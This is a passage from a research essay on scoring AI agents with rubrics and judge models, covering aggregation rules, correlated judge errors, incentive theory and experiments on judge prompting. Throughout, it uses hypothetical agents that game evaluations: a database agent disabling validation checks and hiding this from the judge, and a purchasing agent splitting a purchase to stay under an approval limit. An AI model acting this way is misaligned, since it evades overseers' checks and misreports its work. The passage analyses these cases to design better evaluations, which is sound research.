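| All ten criteria must pass | 60% | 3% |
| At least nine must pass | 91% | 65% |

Under the second rule, an agent can pass with one failed mark, whether that mark is a judge's mistake or a real fault. That may be acceptable if the ten criteria are minor and similar. The rule is a poor one if a criterion is as serious as "did not delete the backups", because an agent that deleted them could still pass.

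False alarms from misconduct detectors compound in the same way. If ten detectors each look for one kind of misconduct and each flags 2% of innocent runs, together they flag 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% of innocent runs. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 contain misconduct and the detectors catch all ten. They will also flag about 181 innocent runs, so about one flagged run in 19 will contain misconduct.

Correlated errors make averaging less effective, but they lower the combined false-alarm rate. If all ten detectors raised their false alarms on the same runs, the combined rate would stay at 2%. With the usual kind of positive dependence, the true rate is between 2% and 18%, and the evaluator has to measure it on runs without gaming.

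Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, propose a different way to combine scores, borrowed from the analysis of exams. They treat the pattern of passes and failures as evidence about one underlying quality. Their model estimates how hard each criterion is to meet and how sharply it separates good work from bad. A criterion that good and bad work meet equally often counts for very little, however many points its author gave it. The approach requires every criterion to become easier to meet as quality rises. That seems reasonable for the quality of an essay, but less so for the database run, where finishing the task and following the instructions conflict.

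### Faults that averaging cannot remove

More accurate scoring does not help with a fault that no criterion covers. Suppose the database agent leaves an administrator's password in a log file that every employee can read. None of the five criteria mentions passwords, so even a perfect judge would deduct no marks for this.

This kind of gap may be common. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzed 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something in a response, and only 8.6% was for avoiding something. Those rubrics were for written answers, and an agent that acts in the world has many more ways to do something it shouldn't.

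An agent's conduct can also be unacceptable as a whole even when each part is acceptable. Suppose a company lets a purchasing agent spend up to $500 without approval, and the agent buys a $6,000 server as fifteen orders for parts at $400 each. A judge who scores each order against the limit will correctly pass all fifteen. Fifteen unrelated $400 orders would get the same scores, so no rule for combining those scores can distinguish the two runs. Someone has to assess the orders together, using either a criterion about total spending or a final judgement based on the trajectory as well as the scores.

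Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, count one aspect of quality for each of an agent's T tools and one more for each pair of tools that interact. This gives T + αT(T − 1)/2 aspects, where α is the share of pairs that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools produce 55 aspects and 20 tools produce 210. An evaluation budget that grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools will therefore cover a shrinking share of these aspects as the agent gains tools.

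The count is right, but the conclusion is too pessimistic for many practical cases because it assumes that each aspect needs its own evaluation work. A criterion such as "no customer data leaves the company's servers" applies to every pair of tools that could move data, and the evaluator doesn't have to list the pairs. This is a reason to write some criteria about outcomes that must never occur, in addition to criteria about the proper use of each tool.

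### Paying for what one can measure

The analysis so far has assumed that the agent ignores the scoring. Economists have studied what happens when employees respond to it. The central paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), starts from a dispute about whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters said that this would make teachers work harder. Opponents said that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and spoken communication so that they could drill the skills on the test.

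In a simple version of the model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills, which the school can measure, and t₂ into higher-order thinking, which it can't. The teacher's private cost of effort is C(t₁, t₂), and the school's benefit is B(t₁, t₂). The school pays a fixed wage plus α for each unit of measured performance, and the teacher adds effort to basic skills until the cost of a little more effort there equals α. If the two kinds of teaching compete for the same attention, raising t₁ makes t₂ more costly, so the teacher puts less effort into higher-order thinking.

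Leaving aside the teacher's dislike of uncertain pay, the best rate for the school is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, built from the second derivatives of the cost function, is the amount of unmeasured effort that the teacher gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose a unit of basic skills is worth 1, a unit of higher-order thinking is worth 2, and each unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of higher-order thinking. Then α = 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, so the school should pay nothing for test scores, even though it values basic skills and can measure them.

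Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor whose work is worthless without some quality that nobody can measure, such as attention to detail. They prove that the best contract of the kind they consider is then a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time. The result depends on people doing some good work without a bonus. The nearest equivalent for a language model is good behaviour learned in earlier training. If a model has learned none, there is no good behaviour to protect by withholding the reward for measured work.

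The same model suggests two remedies other than weaker incentives. An employer can restrict the competing activity, which for the database company means denying the agent permission to switch off validation checks. An employer can also separate easily measured jobs from those that are hard to measure, for instance by having one agent move the records and another, with no stake in the result, write the report.

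Language models don't get tired, so Wang and Huang replace the teacher's limited attention with the finite computation available for a task. In their model, a quality's weight in the agent's behaviour is λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't. Here wᵢ is the quality's real importance, rᵢ is its weight in the score (not the error correlation above), and λ is the extent to which behaviour follows the score instead of the developer's real aims. They prove that, with diminishing returns and a fixed budget, the agent underinvests in uncovered qualities whenever λ is above zero.

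The size of the loss depends on λ. If two qualities are equally important, the judge scores only one of them, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, then the ideal split is half and half. With λ = 0.5, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the scored quality and total value drops by 5%. With λ = 0.9, it puts in 99% and value drops by 23%. So although the proof shows that distortion is unavoidable, it doesn't show whether the distortion matters much in a given case. The proof also compares the agent with an ideal one, and an agent that falls short of the ideal may still be much better than it was before training.

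Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when optimisation goes on indefinitely. In their example, the value of a content feed is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The total is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the minimum for each attribute is zero, a system that optimises only the first two will raise them to 7.1 each and push the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, true value rises for a while before it falls, so early results can look reassuring.

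Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can become arbitrarily large if the omitted attributes can fall far enough and the good states of the world are limited in a certain technical sense. Their model assumes that, at the limit, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Real qualities sometimes improve together, and careful reasoning may make an agent both more accurate and more honest. They also show that a person who keeps revising the objective can do better than one who fixes it at the start. A developer could do this by adding a criterion about passwords after finding a password in the log.

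### The reward for meeting one more criterion

Omitted criteria are only part of the problem, because an agent can also choose among the listed ones. What it gains by improving on one of them depends on the aggregation rule. Let pᵢ be the probability that the judge marks criterion i as met, and let the weights wᵢ sum to 1. Under a weighted sum,

expected reward = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ.

The marginal reward for criterion i, the derivative with respect to pᵢ, is simply wᵢ. It is the same however badly the agent does on everything else. Under an all-or-nothing rule with independent marks,

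expected reward = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ,

and the marginal reward for criterion i is the product of all the other probabilities. Improving on one criterion pays only to the extent that the rest are likely to hold. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) derives both results, along with a mixed version in which several all-or-nothing groups each carry a weight. The marginal reward there is the group's weight times the product of the other probabilities in the group.

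Suppose the database task has five equally weighted criteria. One of them, "instructions kept", is hard because the agent usually switches off the check, and the judge marks it as met in only 10% of attempts. The other four are easy, and the judge marks each as met in 80% of attempts. Suppose also that a given amount of training can raise the chance of meeting one easy criterion by 10 percentage points or the hard one by 2.

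| | One easy criterion | The hard criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal reward, weighted sum | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Marginal reward, all-or-nothing | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Gain from the training, weighted sum | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| Gain from the training, all-or-nothing | 0.005 | 0.008 |

Under the weighted sum, the same amount of training raises the score five times as much when it goes into an easy criterion rather than a hard one, because the two have equal weight but the easy one takes much less training to improve. Under all-or-nothing, training on the hard criterion raises the score more, because the agent already meets the others most of the time and the hard one limits its score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that, in a clinical training experiment, changing only the aggregation recovered part of the quality lost under a weighted sum.

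Under all-or-nothing scoring, the agent in this example is rarely rewarded, because it meets all five criteria in only 4% of attempts. Some common training methods compare several attempts at the same task and learn from the differences in reward. With eight attempts, all eight fail 72% of the time, and the method learns nothing from them. If the chance of meeting the hard criterion were 1%, all eight would fail 97% of the time. A weighted sum gives the method differences to learn from at every stage, which is a good reason for the popularity of weighted sums.

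A more serious problem is that pᵢ is the probability that the judge *marks* the criterion as met. An agent can raise it by following the instructions or by hiding that it didn't. The all-or-nothing rule roughly doubles the marginal reward for the hard criterion, from 0.20 to 0.41, and does the same for successful concealment.

The rule can even make concealment the only way to score above 0. If the agent has no way to repair the 1,200 phone numbers, it can't meet both "task done" and "instructions kept". An agent that stops and asks for help scores 0, and so does one that switches off the check and admits it. Only an agent that switches off the check and fools the judge can score 1. Under the earlier unequal weights, where "task done" counts for 0.4, the agent that asked for help scored 0.60.

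A mixed rule avoids this trap. "Instructions kept" and "honest report" act as gates, so an agent that fails either gets a reward of zero, and the weighted sum sets the reward for agents that pass both. The agent that asks for help keeps its 0.60, and both agents that switch off the check get zero if the judge catches them. The rule resembles the exception for deal-breakers in the Mediating Assessments Protocol. It still depends on a judge who is hard to fool about the gates, so extra checking is most valuable there.

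Criteria that score intermediate steps can also keep an agent from finishing its task. In the example analysed by *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), even a small reward for reaching an intermediate goal can make a policy stay there indefinitely. A database agent that earned a point for every validation check might likewise keep running checks. The example relies on the policy collecting the intermediate reward repeatedly, so a rubric that gives the point once per run is much safer, though it may still reward a check whose result the agent ignores.

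### Holistic verdicts as proxies

None of this shows that a single overall verdict would be safer. A holistic score also depends on features of the trajectory, and each feature has a marginal reward even if nobody has written it down. If a confident summary raises the judge's score by 0.05 and takes no extra steps, while repairing the phone numbers raises it by 0.10 and takes 80 steps, training will favour the summary first. The same comparison of reward and effort applies to easy and hard criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites earlier work showing that holistic judges and reward models are prone to favour length and style.

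A judge that values the right things can also go wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) analyses agents that value all the attributes people value, and finds conditions under which optimising their values still leads to catastrophe. In one of its examples, a proxy's highest-scoring state is the one people value least. Similarly, a judge giving an overall verdict can consider every criterion but weigh them badly in unusual cases, which a policy may find during training.

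Wang and Huang go further and argue that a holistic score is the worst option, because it compresses every quality into one number and so controls behaviour in only one direction. But this argument would apply equally to a weighted sum of thirty criteria, which is also one number by the time it reaches the training algorithm. Training depends on how that number changes with the policy's behaviour, and a holistic judge may respond to more aspects of behaviour than a short rubric covers. The argument does hold when the agent or the developer receives the separate scores, since those carry information that the total lacks.

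The stronger argument for separate criteria is that they help a developer see what is driving a change in reward. If the average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.8 during training, separate scores show whether the gain came from "instructions kept" or from the four easy criteria. With a holistic score, the developer has to read trajectories to find out. However, a holistic judge can penalize a password left in a log file even if no one listed that as a criterion. The two scoring methods miss different problems, and theory alone can't predict which of these gaps a given policy will exploit first.

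### Hidden, random and numerous criteria

If agents learn what the judge rewards, an obvious response is to keep it secret. As early as 1830, Jeremy Bentham recommended that civil service candidates should not know which part of the syllabus the examiners would test, so that they would have to study all of it.

*Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) compares exams with police patrols to work out when secrecy helps. If drivers know where the police are, they slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they don't know, they obey the limit everywhere or nowhere, depending on the risk. For an exam that tests m items out of n, let V be the effort of learning one item and K the penalty for missing it. If (m/n)K > V, secret random testing makes students learn everything. If (m/n)K < V < K, students learn nothing when the questions are secret, but they learn the m tested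 items when the questions are announced.

An evaluator with 20 criteria and money to check five per run faces the same choice between checking a secret random five and announcing which five it will check. Suppose each criterion takes the agent 1 unit of effort to meet. If the penalty for each failure the judge finds is 10, random checks make the expected penalty for skipping a criterion 2.5, so the agent does best to meet all 20. If the penalty is 3, the expected penalty is 0.75, and the agent does best to ignore all 20. The evaluator would then do better to announce five criteria and check them every time, since the agent would at least meet those five. Secret random checks therefore work better for evaluators who can check often or penalize heavily.

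Random selection of criteria does less to discourage gaming when the alternative is to check the whole rubric. If training keeps each criterion of a weighted sum with probability q, every criterion's expected marginal reward falls from wᵢ to qwᵢ, so the easy criteria still offer the most reward for the effort. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly dropping criteria during training to curb reward hacking. If this works, it must work through something other than the average incentive.

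Hiding the weights has a similar limitation. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an agent with two tasks that knows which one is easier for it, while the employer doesn't. The employer picks at random which task will earn more and tells the agent only after the work is done. A cautious agent works on both tasks to protect itself against a bad draw. Announcing the weights in advance works better if the agent doesn't mind risk enough, if it has no private knowledge of which task is easier, or if the employer has little need for balanced effort. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so it gives the resulting policy no particular reason to avoid risk. A developer who wants balanced effort can reward it directly by requiring the agent to meet several criteria at once.

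Keeping a fixed rubric's text secret doesn't keep the rubric hidden during training, because the policy can learn from its scores what the rubric rewards. Secrecy matters more for an agent that could otherwise read the rubric in its prompt. Criteria that the developer never uses in training can help detect gaming. If the training score rises while the score on these criteria falls, the agent has probably learned to game the rubric.

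Adding criteria helps if they cover something important that the list lacked. But with equal weights, going from five criteria to thirty cuts the reward for meeting a hard criterion from 0.20 to 0.03. If most of the new criteria are easy, the agent can more easily make up for failing the hard one by meeting them. If a run must meet all thirty criteria to pass, and each is judged with 95% accuracy and independent errors, only 21% of flawless runs would pass.

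Coverage may also shrink as agents improve. Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent gains more from making its work hard to evaluate than from doing the work better. They offer a partial argument but no proof. If they are right, the same rubric could work on today's agent and fail on its successor.

### Testable predictions

1. Separate criterion scores will beat the average of an equal number of overall verdicts only where their errors are less correlated or each question is easier to answer.
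2. Under an all-or-nothing rule, judges will reject more flawless runs as the number of criteria grows, and the increase will be slower when their errors coincide.
3. Better judges and more scores for each part will not catch conduct that is wrong only in combination. A criterion or verdict about the whole run can.
4. Training on a weighted sum will improve easy criteria before hard ones. Grouping criteria that must hold together will narrow the gap, provided that some attempts already succeed.
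5. Policies trained on holistic verdicts will also learn to game them, more through length, style and confidence than through easy items on a list.
6. If the same model gets more tools, its performance will drop more on qualities that nobody scores. Wang and Huang propose this test of their own theory.

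## Experiments that change only how a judge model scores

The theory doesn't show how large any of these effects are, and the easiest way to measure them is with experiments on short texts. A researcher takes answers or essays with known labels, keeps the judge model the same, and changes only its instructions or the number of calls. These experiments don't test whether a judge can find one act among 300 steps, but they can separate the effects of changes that the army interview made all at once.

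### Breaking up the answer or the reference

A popular way to make a judge model more careful is to have it split an answer into small claims and check them one by one. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested whether this helps when the judge has a reference answer. The judge labels each candidate answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported. An answer that is correct but leaves out part of the reference counts as partially supported.

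Zhang compared four sets of instructions, each with one call to the judge model per answer:

- **Break up the answer.** The judge lists the claims in the candidate answer and checks each against the reference.
- **Holistic rubric.** The judge considers correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and resistance to style, but lists no claims and gives one verdict.
- **Break up the reference.** The judge lists the claims in the reference and checks whether the candidate answer covers each.
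- **Break up both.**

Each of three datasets supplied 200 questions with two candidate answers per question, or 400 rows per dataset. One candidate is always a copy of the reference answer. TruthfulQA questions invite common misconceptions, and the other candidate is one of these misconceptions. ASQA questions are ambiguous, so a full answer covers several readings, and the other candidate covers only the first half of those readings. QAMPARI questions have many correct answers, and the other candidate lists only the first half of them. The table gives the percentage of rows each judge labelled correctly.

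| Dataset and judge | Break up the answer | Holistic rubric | Break up the reference | Break up both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| ASQA, GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| ASQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 75.5 |
| ASQA, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 81.0 | – | – |
| QAMPARI, Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| QAMPARI, GPT-4.1 | 92.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
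| QAMPARI, Gemini Flash Lite | 95.3 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| QAMPARI, Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3 | 99.5 | – | – |
| TruthfulQA, Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 96.8 |
| TruthfulQA, Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 94.5 | – | – |

Compared with the holistic rubric on ASQA, breaking up the answer was 7 to 16 points less accurate, while breaking up the reference was 12.5 to 21 points more accurate and used 28–29% more tokens. Almost all of the difference comes from the incomplete answers, since every method accepted at least 94% of the copies. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers when it broke up the answer and 87% when it broke up the reference.

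One ASQA question asks when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The reference gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch did not begin until 26 October 1928. The candidate answer gives only the first date. When Opus 4.6 broke the answer into claims, it had one claim to check, which the reference confirmed, so it returned "supported". With the holistic rubric, it noted that the date for the arch was missing and returned "partially supported". When it broke the reference into claims, the answer covered only one of the two dates, and it again returned "partially supported".

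Asking the judge to consider completeness did not solve the problem. A list of the claims in an answer does not include what the answer leaves out. In a smaller test on 50 ASQA rows, Zhang told the claim-by-claim judge to consider "factual accuracy and completeness", and Opus 4.6 still scored 78%, compared with 88–94% for three versions of the holistic rubric.

On TruthfulQA, breaking the answer into claims did at least as well as the holistic rubric for every judge, and clearly better for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6. One question asks which side of the road you must drive on. The reference says it depends on the country, and the candidate answer says the right side. Opus 4.6 called this "partially supported" under the holistic rubric but correctly rejected it when checking the claim on its own. Zhang suggests that checking claims one by one helps a judge notice contradictions but not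 omissions. Breaking up both the answer and the reference did not combine the benefits of each. On ASQA, its results fell between those of the holistic rubric and those of breaking up only the reference, and it used 71–74% more tokens than the holistic rubric.

An agent's final report raises the same problem. Suppose the database agent reports only that all 200,000 records are in the new database. A judge that breaks up the report will pass it, because the statement is true. One that starts from the company's instructions has to look into the validation checks, and can find step 140. Writing criteria from the task is therefore closer to breaking up the reference.

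### When the labels change, so does the winner

Whether the bridge answer should lose marks is debatable, since the question asked only when construction started. Zhang relabelled 60 of the rows by hand, judging whether each answer was factually correct. The new labels differed from the old ones on nine rows, all incomplete ASQA answers that Zhang now accepted. One gave the date the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment but not the date Congress passed it.

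The table shows how many of the 60 rows each judge got right, first under the original labels and then under the new ones.

| Judge | Break up the answer | Holistic rubric | Break up the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 53, then 54 | 55, then 52 | 59, then 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49, then 54 | 50, then 53 | 56, then 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 48, then 55 | 50, then 53 | 55, then 52 |

The order of the three methods reverses for every judge. This is weak evidence about which method people would prefer, because the reversal depends on nine answers and one person's opinion, and Zhang may have seen the judges' verdicts before labelling. But it shows that an evaluator needs to decide whether an omission counts as a failure before choosing a method.

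Breaking up the reference can also make a judge too strict. Zhang had two models write answers to 50 ASQA questions and labelled the full answers as supported without checking that they were complete. Judges that broke up the reference accepted only 19–36% of them. Some of those answers probably omitted something, so it is unknown how many were wrongly rejected.

### One criterion per call

In all four of Zhang's methods, the judge writes its checks and verdict in a single response, where each check can influence the next, so the methods don't test independent scoring.

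Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two ways of scoring 5,003 pairs, each made up of one text and one criterion. The texts came from nine human-labeled datasets, including chemistry answers, medical advice, learners' essays and chatbot dialogues. Three judge models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored every pair twice, once with a single criterion in each call and once with the whole rubric in view, still returning a separate verdict on each criterion.

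| | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the whole rubric minus accuracy with one criterion per call, in points | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| The same without the learners' essays | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Verdicts that differed between the two runs | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that changed when the same whole-rubric call was repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Cost of separate calls relative to whole-rubric calls | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.23 |

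Separate calls did not make these judges more accurate overall. If anything, reading the whole rubric helped a little, but that gain came from the essays, where it raised Luna's accuracy by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1. Of the 27 comparisons (three judges on nine sets), only these two remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Reading the whole rubric lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on one other set and Gemini's by 4.5 on another.

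The gain on the essays may have little to do with how well the judges distinguish criteria. Human raters placed 36.3% of the essay scores in the top two of five levels, while none of the three judges placed more than 4.2% there in the run with separate calls. Luna and Gemini scored somewhat less harshly when they read the whole rubric, which alone would make more of their scores agree with the human ones. The two runs were also eight days apart, so changes to the models could explain part of any difference.

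The runs disagreed on many individual verdicts, more often than two identical runs did. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference, meaning that the verdict on one criterion depends on which other criteria are in the same call, and in what order, even when the text is unchanged. On a set of medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave 88.7% of criteria the same verdict when it judged them alone as when it judged them together with others, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of the conversations. Those two figures are consistent with scattered changes, because if ten criteria each independently had an 88.7% chance of matching, all ten would match 0.887¹⁰ ≈ 30% of the time. Random variation explains little of these changes, since repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time.

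*Mitigating Rubric Interference* treats the verdict a judge gives when it scores a criterion alone as correct, and trains judges to give the same verdict when they score several criteria together. The near-zero change in accuracy that Rao and Callison-Burch found is a reason to doubt that assumption. Separate calls may still be worth paying for under an all-or-nothing rule, where one changed verdict can reverse the result, because they at least keep the order of the criteria from affecting it.

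Older judges benefited much more from separate calls. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They measured agreement with people by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two raters put the items in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. For yes-no questions about whether a response had followed its instructions, the results were:

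| | All questions in one call | One question per call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.166 | 0.445 |

Both models leaned heavily towards "yes" when they answered all the questions together. On essays the differences were smaller, but scores from separate calls agreed better with the human scores in 20 of 26 comparisons.

The most likely reason for the conflict with Rao and Callison-Burch is that the studies used different kinds of judges. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answer without reasoning at length, while Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek all reasoned first and may have worked through each criterion before writing any verdict. Neither study tested the same model with and without reasoning, so this is a guess. If it is right, an evaluator with a small, fast judge has more to gain from separate calls.

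Huynh and colleagues also report a tau of 0.536 for GPT-4o and 0.470 for Llama when the models gave one overall score for following instructions, both higher than with separate questions. They conclude that breaking up a rubric does not reliably improve agreement with people. But these figures don't show which method gives the better overall judgment, because the researchers compared the models' overall scores with people's overall scores and the models' yes-no answers with people's yes-no answers.

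### Halo in judge models

If a judge's general impression influences every score, scoring each criterion in a separate call should weaken the link between the scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested this as part of a larger audit of twelve judge models. The author registered most of the audit's hypotheses and methods before collecting data. The main material was 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which awards 0 to 200 points on each of five competencies.

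The audit measures residual halo. A statistical model first predicts each score from the essay's quality, the competency's difficulty and the judge's harshness. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. If the model predicts 120 for both grammar and argument and the judge gives 160 for both, both residuals are +40. When residuals on different competencies tend to rise and fall together across many essays, something other than those three factors is linking the scores. Residual halo is the average correlation between these residuals, and it is 0 if there is no such link.

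When eleven of the twelve judges scored the same English essays as trained human raters, on the same criteria, they showed less residual halo than the humans. A first comparison had made the judges look no better than the humans, but the two groups had rated different essays on different criteria. In that comparison, the twelve judges averaged 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49, while the human raters had values of 0.00–0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on another.

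| | Judge models | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| First English set | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second English set | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The author rightly considers the question unresolved. The human raters' values on the first set rose from almost nothing to about 0.4 only because the statistical model now fitted the humans and the judges together. The humans' scores had not changed. With eleven judges and two humans, the estimate of each essay's quality probably reflects the judges' scores more than the humans', so a departure that both humans share looks like halo. That would favour the judges in the comparison.

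Evidence from news summaries also suggests that judge models can tell criteria apart. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judges separated four criteria about as sharply as experts did, and far more sharply than crowd workers. However, the criteria whose scores moved together differed between the judges and the experts. A judge can therefore give a text different scores on different criteria and still be wrong about where the text is strong and weak.

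In a later test with six of the cheaper judges on the Portuguese essays, scoring each competency in its own call cut the median residual halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. If residual halo equalled the error correlation r in the earlier formula, the error variance of an average of five scores would fall from 0.45s² to 0.33s². That would be a worthwhile gain, but the audit doesn't report whether the totals became more accurate, and the results of Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the gain may be small in practice.

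Reducing halo also does not correct a judge that is too harsh. All twelve judges had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, but on the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the harshest scored the same essays an average of 219 points lower than the most lenient. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheap judges wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. Adjusting its scores by its average error on 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10%, but it then wrongly passed 16%. Someone who evaluates agents with a pass mark on a weighted sum could gain more from a few dozen human-scored trajectories than from extra judge calls.

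### Errors that judges share

Using several judge models is another way to obtain separate scores, but it works only if the models make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined this with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Such models might fail on different cases from judges that reason in words.

They took Jev's twelve most confident errors from each of seven sets, 84 in all, and checked how Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek had answered on the same texts. Of the 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the judges' errors were unrelated to Jev's, the expected share would be 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and correct label. For the Decider's confident errors, the share was 86.5%, against an expected 47.9%. More expensive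 models from the same three companies repeated Jev's wrong answers 94.8% of the time.

Some of these may not be errors, because some of the human labels are open to dispute. Jev made 72 confident errors on texts that several people had rated, and the raters had disagreed among themselves on 62 of them. But disputed labels don't easily explain why the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets that use graded levels. On the learners' essays, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, the judges' average agreement was 0.38 with one another and 0.18 with the labels. Combining the judges' verdicts never reliably beat the best single judge, which fits Kohli's estimate that nine judges amount to two effective votes.

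Agreement among judges is a poor guide for improving a rubric. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judge models score texts on small sub-criteria, then had another model rewrite more clearly the sub-criteria on which the judges disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among several raters and corrects for chance. The judges' agreement with experts did not detectably change (−0.007 on Kendall's tau). On two other datasets, the rewriting had no reliable effect on either kind of agreement.

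Han and Kim also tested the effect of the list format alone by presenting the original guidelines as a list of sub-criteria, without changing what the judges had to score. Agreement among the judges fell slightly, from 0.577 to 0.556 on the summaries and from 0.375 to 0.358 on medical conversations.

### Taking the rubric away

A rubric usually contains criteria, with points for each level, and a description of the right answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) separated these two parts on twelve open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Six judges (two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort) graded the same answers under three conditions. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than between judges.

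| What the judge receives | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Criteria, levels and any official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria and levels made no measurable difference to reliability. Removing the official answer as well made the judges agree less with each other and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. Reliability fell mainly on questions that a judge cannot solve itself. One mathematics question kept its full spread of scores without the official answer, presumably because the judges could work out the solution, while some other questions kept only about a third of theirs. More reasoning effort by the judge helped a little once the official answer was removed, but made no difference when it was present.

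No human marked these exams, so the reliability figures measure agreement, which the previous experiments show can be misleading. They are more credible because, in the main study, an empty answer sheet always scored zero and a sheet containing the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. The effect was in the same direction in Zhang's tests, which measure accuracy against labels. Without a reference answer, accuracy on 40 TruthfulQA rows fell from at least 95% to between 55% and 75%.

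Agents still need criteria despite these two results. An exam question has an official answer that already contains most of what the criteria ask for, but a long task usually has many acceptable outcomes and no model solution, so the criteria have to supply the missing facts. With a criterion like "The validation check is on at the end of the run", a judge knows what to look for, much as it would with an official answer. With "the agent followed instructions", it has to work that out itself. Open-ended agent work may be more like essay writing than exam questions, and the essay results are discouraging. Whether the judges had a 26-level rubric or no guidance at all, their scores for six models' essays were within 4% of full marks of each other. Lin can't tell whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't distinguish them.

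### Wording that gives away the score

Criteria can also influence a judge in ways their writers did not intend. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a small text classifier to predict a judge's verdicts on medical answers from the criteria alone. Its balanced accuracy was 80–88% across answers by four models. This measure averages the accuracy on criteria marked as met with the accuracy on those marked as unmet, so guessing gives 50%. Words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in the criteria that the judge marked as unmet.

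There is an innocent explanation. Some criteria are harder than others, and a classifier can learn that weak models rarely state an exact dose. Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests in which difficulty could not explain the verdicts:

- They took 493 criteria and had a model write one answer to satisfy each and another to violate it. The judge changed its verdict in the right direction for only 37.7% of the pairs, and in the wrong direction for 17.8%.
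- They kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. In most of the others, the judge marked both the criterion and its opposite as unmet.

The second test is weaker than it looks, because an answer can fail both versions of a criterion. For example, an answer that never mentions antibiotics satisfies neither "recommends an antibiotic" nor "advises against antibiotics". The first test doesn't have this problem, and the judge did badly on it. But the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and a similarly small model wrote the test answers, so current judges may do much better. An evaluator can check their own judge by running the same kind of paired test before using a rubric. For the database task, the evaluator would give the judge two logs that are identical except that in one the agent switches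 off the check.

### Which parts of the structure helped

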